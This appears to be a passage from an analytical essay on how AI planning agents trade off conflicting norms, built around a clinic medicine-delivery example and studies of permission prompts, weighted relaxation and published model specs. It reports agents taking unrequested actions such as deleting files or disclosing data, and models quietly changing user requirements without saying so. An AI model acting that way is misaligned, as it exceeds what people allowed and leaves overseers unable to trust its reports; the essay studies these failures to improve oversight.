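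The same post describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline people in the field call *approval fatigue*.

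Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing prompts with its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Software developer Simon Willison accepts that fatigue is real and that automatic checking is better than constant prompts, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

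Reports of actual incidents also suggest that prompts often fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt told the user too little, for example by showing a routine command that ran a script with harmful contents. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

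Careful review doesn't always reveal a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents that wrote code. The supervisors ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The clinic's manager could likewise study the three options carefully without suspecting that the planner had left out a driver who was on duty.

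### Fewer, grouped and neutral requests

One remedy is to ask less often, which is easy for a solver-guarded planner because it needs to escalate only when no plan complies. But fewer requests don't guarantee better answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action.

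| Group | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when shown | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model screens first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The two groups that saw fewer requests did not block more of the unrequested actions than the group that saw everything, and the group with its own rules blocked clearly fewer. The approval rates are harder to compare, because people in this third group saw only actions that their own rules had marked "ask". An unrequested action isn't always unwanted. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, but 35% also approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet.

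Another remedy is to have the person approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, though they may reject one because they prefer a different design rather than because they have spotted a danger.

For the clinic, grouping means asking about the courier's fee and the call to the nurse together, since neither approval is useful without the other. The grouping should follow the correction sets. If the agent bundled ten unrelated exceptions into one request, the manager might approve disclosing a record to get the other nine.

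The agent can also present the options without recommending one. Yan's prompts described each action without recommending approval, and people still approved many actions that nobody had asked for. Neutral wording may therefore not help much if the person doesn't see what the action will lead to.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to show this. Their 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which would have broken a restriction the user had set. In one example, the agent wants to send an approved auditor a file built from data that the user had said not to share. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

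| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version described the consequence, such as where the file's contents came from, but left the volunteers to judge whether it broke the restriction. Most of the improvement came from providing the information at all. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Approvals of harmless requests also fell slightly.

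All these permission studies used yes-or-no questions, where "yes" lets the work continue. The manager would have to choose among three plans, so she couldn't just approve whatever the agent proposed. She might still get into the habit of picking the first option, especially if conflicts came up every evening. The clinic could vary the order of the options. It could also do what Anthropic did with its testers and occasionally send the manager an invented conflict with one plainly unacceptable option, to see whether she chooses it.

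## Does automatic relaxation make value trade-offs that nobody approved?

Plan A gets a patient's medicine there on time but gives up the patient's privacy by sending their record to the pharmacy. The clinic's manager knows she is making that trade-off when she picks Plan A from a list, but if a solver picks it because its penalty is 5 and Plan B's is 6, perhaps nobody ever decided to make it.

This objection to automatic relaxation combines three claims: the software trades one value for another, nobody entitled to approve the trade-off did so, and nobody hears about it afterwards. These claims need separate answers because a system can make an approved trade-off, or make an unapproved one and report it in full.

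### Nearly every response makes a trade-off

A trade-off means accepting a loss on one norm to avoid a loss on another. The agent makes one when it uses the clinic's weights to select Plan A. It also makes one if it uses a ranking that selects Plan B, which gives up the spending limit and the nurse's free evening to protect the record and the deadline. If the agent refuses, it keeps the three prohibitions and gives up the deadline. If it escalates, the manager decides which trade-off to make, provided she answers in time.

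The exception is a norm that no plan could keep anyway. Suppose every road is closed and nothing can arrive by 20:00. N2 is then impossible on its own, and {N2} is the only minimal correction set. An agent that delivers late and keeps the other three norms has given up nothing that it could have kept. The same holds whenever there is only one minimal correction set, because every norm in it must then be impossible by itself. A trade-off between whole norms therefore needs at least two such sets, and the clinic has three. (If the clinic measures lateness in minutes, a trade-off can return, since disclosing the record might shorten the delay.)

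So the software does trade values in the clinic, but so would a refusal or a decision by the manager. An objection to *automatic* relaxation has to be that nobody approved the trade-off or that the system didn't report it, and both depend on how people build the system.

### Where unapproved choices enter

A user can approve trade-offs in advance. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) gives the example of a trip to the supermarket for bread and ice cream. The user lists the changes they would accept if that is impossible and sets a penalty for each: 5 for bread from a local bakery, 7 for ice cream from the nearest shop, and 12 for no ice cream.

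In many other designs, part of the decision comes from somewhere else:

| Where the choice enters | Effect in the clinic | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Default weights | privacy counts as much as the rule about off-duty staff | the developers of the solver |
| Ties | with equal weights, the agent discloses the record or leaves the patient waiting | the solver's search order |
| Weights written by a language model | "high" and "medium" become 3 and 1, or 3 and 2, and the plan changes | the language model |
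| The measure of violation | a delay of ten minutes counts the same as one of twelve hours, or the length of a time step or the discount factor decides | the programmer who chose the measure |
| How finely a norm is split | privacy counts once or twice | the person or model that drafted the formulas |

Most of these choices look technical to the people who make them. A default weight of 1 is a reasonable choice for software library developers who know nothing about the clinic. The manager could approve a list of norms and a table of weights without learning about any of these choices.

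### One norm or two

The last row is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a record consists of a diagnosis and a prescription, and N1 bans sending either without consent. The language model that drafts the formulas writes two norms instead of one:

- N1a: no diagnosis leaves the clinic without the patient's consent.
- N1b: no prescription leaves the clinic without the patient's consent.

The programmer gives every privacy formula a weight of 5. The outside pharmacy needs both documents, so Plan A breaks both formulas.

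| Version | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 is one formula | 5 | 6 | 10 | A |
| N1 is two formulas | 10 | 6 | 10 | B |
| N1, N3 and N4 are each two formulas | 10 | 12 | 10 | A or C |
| All four norms are two formulas | 10 | 12 | 20 | A |

(The table assumes that each half keeps the full weight of the original norm and that a plan breaks both halves or neither.)

Splitting N1 keeps the record in the clinic, although nobody has changed their mind about privacy, money or the nurse. Many people would prefer that result, but it isn't reassuring, because the calculation favours whichever subject the drafter happened to write up in the most detail, and next time that might be the spending rules.

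Checking the translation would not reveal the problem. N1a and N1b together forbid exactly what N1 forbids, so a reviewer who compares the formulas with the policy clause by clause will correctly find both versions faithful. If all the norms were hard constraints, the two versions would accept the same plans. They differ only when plans are penalized for breaking norms. A program that looks for duplicates would miss the problem too, because N1a and N1b are not equivalent. A plan that sends only the prescription breaks one and satisfies the other.

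That difference is also a good reason to split the norm, since the planner can then favour a pharmacy that needs only the prescription. The clinic could divide the original weight, for example into 3 for the diagnosis and 2 for the prescription, or apply a single penalty to the pair. For a single penalty, the programmer adds a true-or-false variable b, the hard constraints N1a ∨ b and N1b ∨ b, and the soft constraint ¬b with a weight of 5. A plan that breaks either or both formulas must make b true, which incurs the penalty of 5 once.

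Both repairs keep the total at 5 however many formulas the drafter writes, but they don't help if the clinic's handbook itself has six rules on privacy and one on punctuality, each with its own weight.

A full ranking is less sensitive to splitting. If N1a and N1b take N1's place, a plan that keeps N1 still beats one that breaks it, unless the planner has already chosen between them on a higher norm. Splitting can change only the choice between two plans that both breach privacy. Priority levels are more sensitive to splitting when the planner counts the broken norms on each level. Suppose N1 and N2 are both "high" and the courier is unavailable. Plans A and C each break one high norm, so they tie. After the split, Plan A breaks two, so the planner chooses Plan C and the patient waits until morning.

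### Car buyers whose wishes cannot all be met

If nobody has approved any weights, an agent can try to infer them from what a person says. Kurmaz (2026) tested this in *AWARE-US* with 122 car requests that matched nothing in the catalogue. Each request had a fixed part, such as an automatic Lexus sedan with rear-wheel drive, and two or four further constraints, such as the model, the size or the fuel.

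Kurmaz gave each further constraint a hidden weight, and the agent was supposed to drop the constraint with the lowest weight. GPT-5 turned the weights into a short description of the buyer. One buyer insisted on a particular vehicle model but was "extremely flexible" about the fuel. The agent then asked one question about each constraint, and a language model playing the buyer answered.

The test covered three small models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B) and several ways to choose what to drop:

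- A *solver-style* baseline, adapted from Hao and colleagues' travel planner, found the clash and repaired the request without considering what mattered to the buyer.
- A *greedy* baseline dropped the constraint that left the shortest non-empty list of cars.
- *Pairwise ranking* asked the language model which of two constraints mattered more, for every pair.
- *Local weights* came from the language model after each answer, and *global weights* came from one reading of the whole dialogue.

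The table shows how often, in percent, each method dropped the intended constraint, with the models in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama.

| Method | Four constraints, one workable repair | Four constraints, dropping any one works | Two constraints, dropping either works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver-style | 14.6 / 12.2 / 0.0 | 10.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 4.9 / 12.2 |
| Greedy | 43.9 / 61.0 / 7.3 | 12.5 / 20.0 / 5.0 | 48.8 / 51.2 / 29.3 |
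| Pairwise ranking | 48.8 / 61.0 / 14.6 | 12.5 / 10.0 / 2.5 | 48.8 / 41.5 / 19.5 |
| Local weights | 46.3 / 51.2 / 17.1 | 55.0 / 25.0 / 20.0 | 63.4 / 56.1 / 41.5 |
| Global weights | 65.9 / 63.4 / 31.7 | 40.0 / 42.5 / 22.5 | 65.9 / 48.8 / 53.7 |

(Kurmaz swaps the labels of the last two settings between tables. The columns here follow the number of constraints that the agents extracted.)

The solver-style baseline recommended a car every time, but rarely by giving up the wish the buyer cared about least. Taken at face value, this is the failure that critics of automatic relaxation fear, in which the agent always returns something and the buyer gets no sign that it gave up the wrong wish.

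The figures for the first setting don't fit its definition, though. In that setting, only one of the four constraints yields any cars when dropped, and it is always the one with the lowest weight. An agent that finds a car by dropping a single constraint must therefore have dropped the intended one, even if it knows nothing about the buyer. Yet with Gemma, the solver-style baseline found a car by relaxing the request in every case but matched the intended constraint in only 12.2%. It may have dropped several constraints, loosened a numeric limit instead of dropping a constraint, or misread the buyer's answers. Trial and error would be enough to solve this setting, although Kurmaz describes it as sharply sensitive to preferences. With Gemma, the greedy baseline, which ignores preferences, did almost as well as global weights.

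The middle column is a better test, because dropping any one of the four constraints works and only the buyer's priorities determine which one to drop. Choosing at random would be right about a quarter of the time. The solver-style baseline scored 10%, 0% and 0%. Scores that far below chance suggest it was again doing something other than dropping one constraint, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary solver would drop the wrong one.

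Inferred weights did better, but the best combination, local weights with Qwen, was right in only 55% of cases, even though the buyers had almost told the agent which constraint to drop. Fine-tuning Qwen raised the rate for global weights from 40% to 56% on a held-out set of about 25 cases, or four more correct answers. Larger and newer models may well infer buyers' preferences more accurately.

These constraints are also consumer preferences, not norms. The buyer wrote them all, can give up any of them, and sees the recommended car before paying for it. The clinic's privacy norm protects a patient who is not part of the agent's conversation with the manager. An agent that inferred the manager's priorities perfectly would still not have the patient's consent. Even for the manager, a correct guess only predicts what she would have said if asked.

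### What gets recorded

A lack of reporting is easier to fix than a lack of approval. Once a solver has chosen a plan, the planner can check each soft constraint and log any that the plan breaks, for example "Plan A, N1 broken, penalty 5." The relaxations are then no longer hidden, but someone still has to read the log.

That line records that N1 was broken, but not what the agent avoided by breaking it. A manager who reads it may assume that disclosure was unavoidable. To report the alternative, the planner has to run one more query for the lowest-penalty plan that keeps N1. The entry could then read: "N1 was broken. Keeping it would have meant spending 120 euros over the limit and calling an off-duty nurse. That plan had a penalty of 6, and the chosen plan had 5." This shows the manager why the agent gave up privacy and how close the penalties were.

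Some trade-offs never appear as violations. If a language model has added an exception to N1 without anyone noticing, the log will show full compliance. A mistaken fact can have the same effect. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, also relax norms by weight, but they distinguish the choice that is best given the agent's beliefs from the one that is best given the facts. They prove that the two coincide under certain conditions, including that the agent's beliefs are true. If an old entry in the clinic's file wrongly says that the patient has consented, the agent calculates a penalty of 0 for Plan A. The record then leaves the clinic and the log shows no violation. Different weights would not have prevented this, because the error is in the file.

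### Language models make the same choices less visibly

The best defence of weighted relaxation is that without it, a language model given the clinic's four norms in a prompt would still have to compromise, and its output might not disclose the compromise.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks and used a language model to classify how they behaved, including what they did when a user's requirements could not all be met. GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative, though some of the smaller ones did not. Qwen's models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. The classifier agreed with the majority of human annotators in about 84% of the cases checked.

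Observing a model is a more reliable way to learn its habits than asking it about them. Across the 23 kinds of behaviour in the study, models' descriptions of themselves matched what they did most often only about half the time.

Written principles don't settle a model's choices either. AI companies publish documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave, and they use them in training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations in which such a document fails to give an answer:

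1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "business optimization" and "task adherence".
2. Language models wrote a user request for each pair that forced a choice between the two values, along with versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one of them.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
4. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value.

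Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Some of this disagreement reflects differences between companies. For example, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. Companies may want their models to differ, so disagreement between models does not show that their value trade-offs lack approval.

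Five of the models came from OpenAI, however, which had published a detailed specification for its models. Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge the answers against it. All five models broke the specification in 0.7% of the scenarios where they largely agreed and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. In one of the high-disagreement scenarios, answering the request would break safety rules, and refusing it would break the instruction to assume that users have good intentions. The specification's norms were therefore infeasible in that scenario, and each model resolved the conflict without a rule for doing so.

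In other scenarios, the specification allowed too wide a range of responses. In one, all five models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but some also suggested other ways for the user to stay safe. The judges found every answer compliant, so, as with a tie between two plans, something other than the written rules determined which answer each model gave.

These findings are limited because the judges gave the same verdict on an answer only about 70% of the time. If one judge's objection is enough, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. The findings also come from models dating from 2024 and 2025. Still, the study shows how much work it takes to discover a language model's priorities from outside, while the clinic's manager can read her planner's priorities in four numbers.

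It is also hard to say who set a language model's priorities. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews such tests, notes that when principles conflict, the annotators and algorithms that rank a model's answers in training have to arbitrate between them and have a lot of discretion in doing so. Thousands of these judgements may have shaped a single answer, and no file lists them.

The comparison makes the solver look better than it is, for two reasons. First, weights cover only the norms that somebody has managed to formalize, and most of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios would be very hard to write as formulas. Second, if a language model wrote the weights, the manager can see that privacy has a weight of 5 but cannot inspect the judgement behind that number.

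### Does approving a method approve its results?

Suppose the manager chose the weights 5, 10, 3 and 3 herself and agreed that the agent should always take the plan with the lowest total. Tonight the agent follows that rule and discloses a record. She can say that she never approved the disclosure, and the programmer can answer that she approved the rule that produced it.

The programmer has a point. People often authorize results they have not seen. A parliament that passes a tax formula authorizes every tax bill that follows from it, though its members never see most of them. If approval covered only the results somebody had considered individually, rules would be useless, because they exist so that people don't have to consider each case. A manager who accepted the weights when she liked the results and disowned them when she didn't would not have adopted a rule.

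But approval covers only what the person had an opinion about. If the manager meant only to rank the norms by importance, any privacy weight between 3 and 10 would have suited her, yet the planner switches from Plan A to Plan B at 6. Her signature therefore does little to justify disclosure, because the outcome depends on where in that range the weight falls, which she did not care about.

If the nurse were on duty, Plan B would break only the spending limit, for a penalty of 3, and the planner would choose it at every privacy weight between 3 and 10. The manager's opinion would then be enough to determine the choice, even if she had never imagined this evening. A planner can check this by solving the problem again with other weights that fit what she said. The chosen plan follows from her opinion if it stays the same. Otherwise, the choice depends on a question she has not answered.

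Even if someone approves each penalty separately, the planner can still make trade-offs that nobody approved, because it has to combine the penalties. In the supermarket example, suppose the supermarket has bread but no ice cream, and there is time to visit only one part of town. The user can get only bread at the supermarket, for a penalty of 12, or get both items at the bakery and the ice cream shop next door, for penalties of 5 and 7. If the planner adds the penalties, the two trips tie, even though the user, who stated all three numbers, would almost certainly prefer the trip that includes ice cream.

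Approval also has to come from someone with the authority to give it. The manager can approve spending the clinic's money and may be able to waive the rule about calling staff at home, but she can't trade away the patient's privacy unless the law or the clinic's agreement with the patient allows it. She could therefore sign a table of weights that includes some she had no authority to set.

### Can one scale hold every norm?

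All weighted methods assume that a single number can measure the loss from breaking any norm. Engesser and Ciabattoni describe their approach as a sort of utilitarian perspective, in which the violations add up to one measure of harm. In the clinic, the sum includes a loss for the patient, a cost for the clinic and a nuisance for the nurse. The total doesn't depend on who bears each loss, so saving the clinic 320 euros can help justify exposing a patient who gets none of the money.

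Some people think that certain values have no common scale, even for one person's own choices. A standard argument for this relies on a slight improvement to one option. Suppose the manager has thought hard and finds neither disclosure nor the 320-euro courier worse than the other. If the two were equally bad, a ten-euro discount would make the courier the better choice. But suppose she still can't say which is worse at 310 euros. Then the two were not equally bad, and no pair of numbers represents her view, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another.

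There might be an exact price at which she ought to change her mind, and she may simply not have worked it out. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether a suitcase is heavier than a box will probably still be unsure after removing a sock from the suitcase, even though both have a definite weight. The clinic example can't show which explanation is right, but a planner's designers don't need to know. Either way, after careful thought, she judges neither plan better within a range of prices, and a numerical weight in the planner replaces that range with a single price.

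The stronger reply is that she has to choose by 18:15 anyway. If she sends the courier tonight and discloses a record next week, somebody could probably find weights that fit both decisions. Those weights would describe what she did, but they would not be evidence that she had been measuring anything or that a planner should use them for a third patient.

A planner can also leave Plan A and Plan B unranked, as Censi and colleagues' partial rankings do, and reject only plans that are worse than one of them. This would shorten the list without selecting a plan, so somebody would still have to choose, or the planner would have to use a fallback rule to choose for them.

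## How can the trade-offs be authorized before the agent acts?

The clinic's staff can compare their norms in advance, without the pressure to book a courier by 18:15. They can name the norms the agent may never relax, decide how to resolve the conflicts they foresee, limit how much the agent may relax the other norms, and require a record of what it did.

### Norms that the agent may never relax

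The programmer exempts a norm from trade-offs by making it a hard constraint. Too many hard norms can leave the agent without a plan. The clinic can avoid this by exempting only the norms that the agent keeps by waiting, which are N1, N3 and N4. If it also exempted N2, somebody would have to decide in advance what the agent does when no plan keeps every hard norm.

### Ruling on conflicts in advance

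The programmer can also use the planner to look for conflicts before any patient is waiting. They list the facts that vary from one evening to the next, run the query for each combination of those facts and collect the minimal correction sets. The people responsible then rule on each conflict.

Suppose four facts vary at the clinic: whether the patient consents, whether a courier is available, whether the courier's fee is within the limit, and whether the nurse is on duty. That makes 16 possible evenings. Plan A complies on the eight with consent, and Plan B complies on one more. Neither plan complies on the other seven, but the manager has only four different cases to decide, because the fee and the nurse's hours don't matter when there is no courier.

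| Evening without consent | Plan A breaks | Plan B breaks | Plan C breaks | Choice with weights 5, 10, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee over the limit, nurse on duty | N1 | N3 | N2 | B |
| Fee within the limit, nurse off duty | N1 | N4 | N2 | B |
| Fee over the limit, nurse off duty | N1 | N3, N4 | N2 | A |
| No courier | N1 | not available | N2 | A |

Seeing the four cases together may change the manager's mind about the weights. Suppose she wants Plan B in the third case as well, but would still disclose the record in the fourth, where there is no courier. N1 must then weigh more than 6 and less than 10, so a weight of 8 reproduces all four of her rulings. If she wouldn't disclose the record in the fourth case either, N1 would have to weigh more than 10, and she might as well make it a hard constraint.

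The exercise can also expose rulings that no set of positive weights can reproduce. This would happen if she chose Plan A in the first case and Plan B in the third. The first ruling would make N1 weigh less than N3, and the other would make it weigh more than N3 and N4 combined. She may have made a mistake, or she may have a reason that the four norms leave out. If she has such a reason, the planner can store her rulings in a table and look them up instead of using weights.

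### How far a weight can move

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how far an input can change before the answer changes. If N2 weighs 10 and N3 and N4 weigh 3 each, Plan A stays optimal only while N1 weighs less than 6, which is Plan B's penalty.

The planner can find such a threshold for any norm with two queries. The first finds the lowest penalty among plans that keep the norm. The second finds the lowest penalty from the other norms among plans that break it. The difference between these two penalties is the weight at which the planner switches between breaking the norm and keeping it.

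| Norm | Current weight | Lowest penalty if kept | Lowest penalty from other norms if broken | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 5 | 6 (Plan B) | 0 (Plan A) | 6 |
| N2 | 10 | 5 (Plan A) | 0 (Plan C) | 5 |
| N3 | 3 | 5 (Plan A) | 3 (Plan B) | 2 |
| N4 | 3 | 5 (Plan A) | 3 (Plan B) | 2 |

The agent breaks a norm that weighs less than its threshold and keeps one that weighs more.

A reviewer can't judge a weight of 5 on its own, since doubling all four weights would change no decision. The threshold lets her judge instead whether disclosing the record is worse than spending 120 euros over the limit and calling a nurse at home. If she thinks so, N1 has to weigh more than 6, and she doesn't need to decide how much worse it is.

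The clinic can also check how far each weight is from its threshold. Raising N1's weight by a fifth would make Plans A and B tie, whereas N2's weight would have to fall by half before Plan C caught up. The clinic could tell the agent to consult a person whenever a small change in the weights would lead to a different plan.

Changing one weight at a time can make a choice look more robust than it is. If N1 rose to 5.5 while N3 and N4 fell to 2.7, no weight would have crossed its threshold in the table, yet Plan B would win because its total weight of broken norms would be 5.4, against 5.5 for the chosen plan. To check for this, the planner can raise the weight of every norm the chosen plan breaks by 10%, lower all other weights by 10%, and solve again. If the same plan still wins, no combination of weight changes within 10% can change the choice.

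### Limits on relaxation

A limit is an additional hard constraint, such as a maximum total penalty of 4 per task. Tonight, that limit would rule out all three plans, so the agent would have to ask.

Limits that seem cautious can also backfire. A limit of one broken norm per task, for example, rules out Plan B, which breaks two, and leaves the agent to choose between disclosing the record and waiting until morning. The effect of a limit on a single quantity is easier to foresee. If the agent may exceed the spending limit by at most 300 euros, it can book tonight's courier but not one who charges 32,000 euros.

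The clinic must also define what counts as one task. An agent that treats thirty deliveries as thirty tasks could overspend by 120 euros each time, for a total of 3,600 euros, without reaching the per-task limit. A monthly cap prevents this if the planner carries the running total from one task to the next.

### What the record should contain

Besides the broken norm and the best rejected alternative, the log entry should record the ruling or the version of the weights the agent applied, who approved it, and which facts the agent took to be true. If a disclosure proves unwelcome, the clinic can then tell whether a bad ruling, an outdated weight or a false entry in the patient's file caused it.

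### Can people say how strict a rule is?

These procedures assume that people can express how much a norm matters. Two studies from the University of Wisconsin–Madison let users try.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner in which GPT-4 writes plans and a model checker tests them against the user's rules. The user sets a slider for each rule, and 100% makes it a hard constraint. Below 100%, the setting controls how likely the rule is to be included in the sample of rules the system checks, not the penalty for breaking it or the amount of violation allowed. A plan that breaks a softened rule can therefore pass because that rule wasn't checked, although the system is also meant to tell the user about violations of soft rules.

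The paper's main example shows how this can go wrong. A family counsellor has to escort three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room. Hospital safety protocols allow only one at a time, and two of the pairs can't be left alone together. The user starts with every rule at 100% but, after the first few attempts fail, lowers rule four to 50%, reasoning that the counsellor might be able to take two people at once.

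But the rules don't conflict. This is the old puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, which can be solved in seven trips. The counsellor first takes across the person who can't be left with either of the others, then returns alone. The counsellor takes the second person across, brings the first one back, takes the third across, returns alone and finally takes the first across again. The language model failed to find this plan, and the user responded by softening a safety rule. A solver that searched for a plan itself could have prevented this, as could a rule against relaxing any norm until the planner has shown that no compliant plan exists.

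Twelve people tested VeriPlan. Each worked through two of three scenarios (the hospital, a dinner party and a busy week) with four versions of the system: the full one, one without sliders, one that didn't let them check how it had translated their rules, and a plain language model. They rated the full system as more useful than the version without sliders (p = 0.047), but the paper also says the differences between these two versions were not significant. With so few people and a p-value close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, the evidence for the sliders is weak.

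In the interviews, ten participants said the sliders helped them express their needs, but four couldn't tell what a given percentage did. Six also turned up rules that the language model kept failing to follow and turned down those it already followed. A setting of 90% could therefore mean that a rule matters a lot or that the model keeps failing to follow it. A planner that used these settings as weights would treat both as importance.

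The follow-up system replaces the numbers with two labels. In Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *U-Define*, users mark each rule as hard or soft. A model checker tests the hard rules, and a language model gives each plan one to five stars for the soft ones. Twelve everyday users planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner, again with four versions of the system:

| Full system compared with | Ratings | Rounds of fixing constraints |
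|---|---|---|
| No labelled rules | higher performance, usefulness and satisfaction | fewer |
| Hard rules only | higher usefulness and satisfaction | more |
| Soft rules only | no significant difference | fewer |

The study didn't test sliders, so it can't show that labels work better than numbers. It shows that people readily sort rules into two groups, but not always by importance. Five participants changed a preference from soft to hard after a plan failed to satisfy it, much as VeriPlan's users had raised the settings for rules that hadn't been followed.

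U-Define also enforces hard rules less strictly than a solver does. It shows three plans in order of how many hard rules they break, so every plan the user sees may break at least one. Six participants reported more frustration when the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation, because they had expected strict enforcement.

Six professionals then tried the system on planning tasks from their own work, such as scheduling a building project. They relied mainly on hard rules and often left the soft ones blank. All six had trouble recalling and entering the many rules they normally follow without thinking. The model checker could not express some of those rules, such as a budget of $3,500.

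If the clinic manager marked N1 as hard and everything else as soft, she would exclude Plan A, but the planner would still need weights, a ranking or a ruling to choose between the courier and the morning delivery. Lee and colleagues suggest that future systems might let users rank or layer their constraints, for example as high, medium and low priority. Somebody must then also decide whether those levels are strict, as with the manager's "high" and "medium" labels.

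### Germany's rules for driverless vehicles

Germany has written a procedure for such conflicts into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). Parliament added the rules for driverless vehicles in 2021, and the technical requirements described here are unchanged in the text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz as amended in May 2026.

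The act treats emergencies separately from ordinary obstructions. In an emergency, where some harm is unavoidable, the vehicle's accident-avoidance system must consider the importance of the interests at stake and give the highest priority to protecting human life. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

The legislature thus ranked human life first and banned one kind of weighting. It didn't rank the interests below human life, and the section doesn't specify whether the number of people in danger should count. A legal article, *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, accordingly describes the act's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

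An ordinary obstruction is closer to the clinic's problem. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane, and the only way past it is across a solid line. The act requires the following:

1. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it puts itself into a *minimal-risk state*. It stops in the safest place possible and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to a human supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them.
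3. The supervisor assesses a proposed manoeuvre and must release it if the data is sufficient and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger road safety.
4. The vehicle's keeper stores the number and times of such releases, along with other driving data.

The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre when the vehicle can't handle the situation itself. If that manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not perform it and must enter the minimal-risk state. The law limits in advance what the supervisor can authorize.

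This procedure combines a safe default with a request to a person, and uses the built-in ranking only when there is no time to ask. The clinic could similarly have the agent consult the manager until 18:14 and apply her earlier rulings only if she hasn't answered by then. It should be more careful about copying the safe default, because a patient may miss a dose while the agent waits, whereas a car stopped safely behind a van mostly loses time.

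The act's list of recorded data includes the manoeuvres that supervisors released but doesn't expressly mention those they turned down, so an inspector could count the exceptions without learning what the alternatives were.

### OpenAI's chain of command

AI companies also publish priority orderings for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, 27 October version) states that the company's goals of empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm, and protecting itself from legal and reputational damage can conflict. It tells the model to handle the trade-offs by following a chain of command. Maginative's article on an earlier update, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's platform-level rules come first, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then requests from users.

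OpenAI's models are not supposed to weigh the company's goals themselves. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal, not one that the models should pursue autonomously.

OpenAI's chain of command ranks the people who give instructions, whereas German law ranks interests, with life at the top. This version of *lex superior*, which puts the higher authority first, works well when a user asks for something that a developer has forbidden. But the clinic's four norms all come from the clinic, so they have the same rank, and the chain would resolve their conflict only if a higher rule also covered medical records.

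A published ordering also doesn't guarantee obedience. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### Conflicts that nobody foresaw

An agent can apply a ruling to a situation that the person who made it didn't foresee. Suppose the manager has ruled that the agent should disclose the record when no courier is available. A month later, the pharmacist on duty is the patient's former husband. The planner's model doesn't include personal relationships, so every fact in it matches the ruling, and the agent sends the record. The manager would probably have ruled differently in this case.

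Harder examples would make this less likely. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a critique of an earlier version of the document, argues that the spec's biggest general flaw is that its worked examples are often set in the "most convenient world". A clinic would make the same mistake if it tested its rulings only on cases with an obvious answer. Sensitivity analysis can suggest harder cases by identifying evenings when two plans have nearly equal penalties.

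When a conflict matches no ruling, the agent needs a general instruction, such as to stop and ask. It also has to recognise that no ruling applies. This is easy with a table of rulings, because the agent can check whether the case is listed. This is harder with weights, because they produce an answer for every combination of norms, including those nobody has considered.

### Too many combinations

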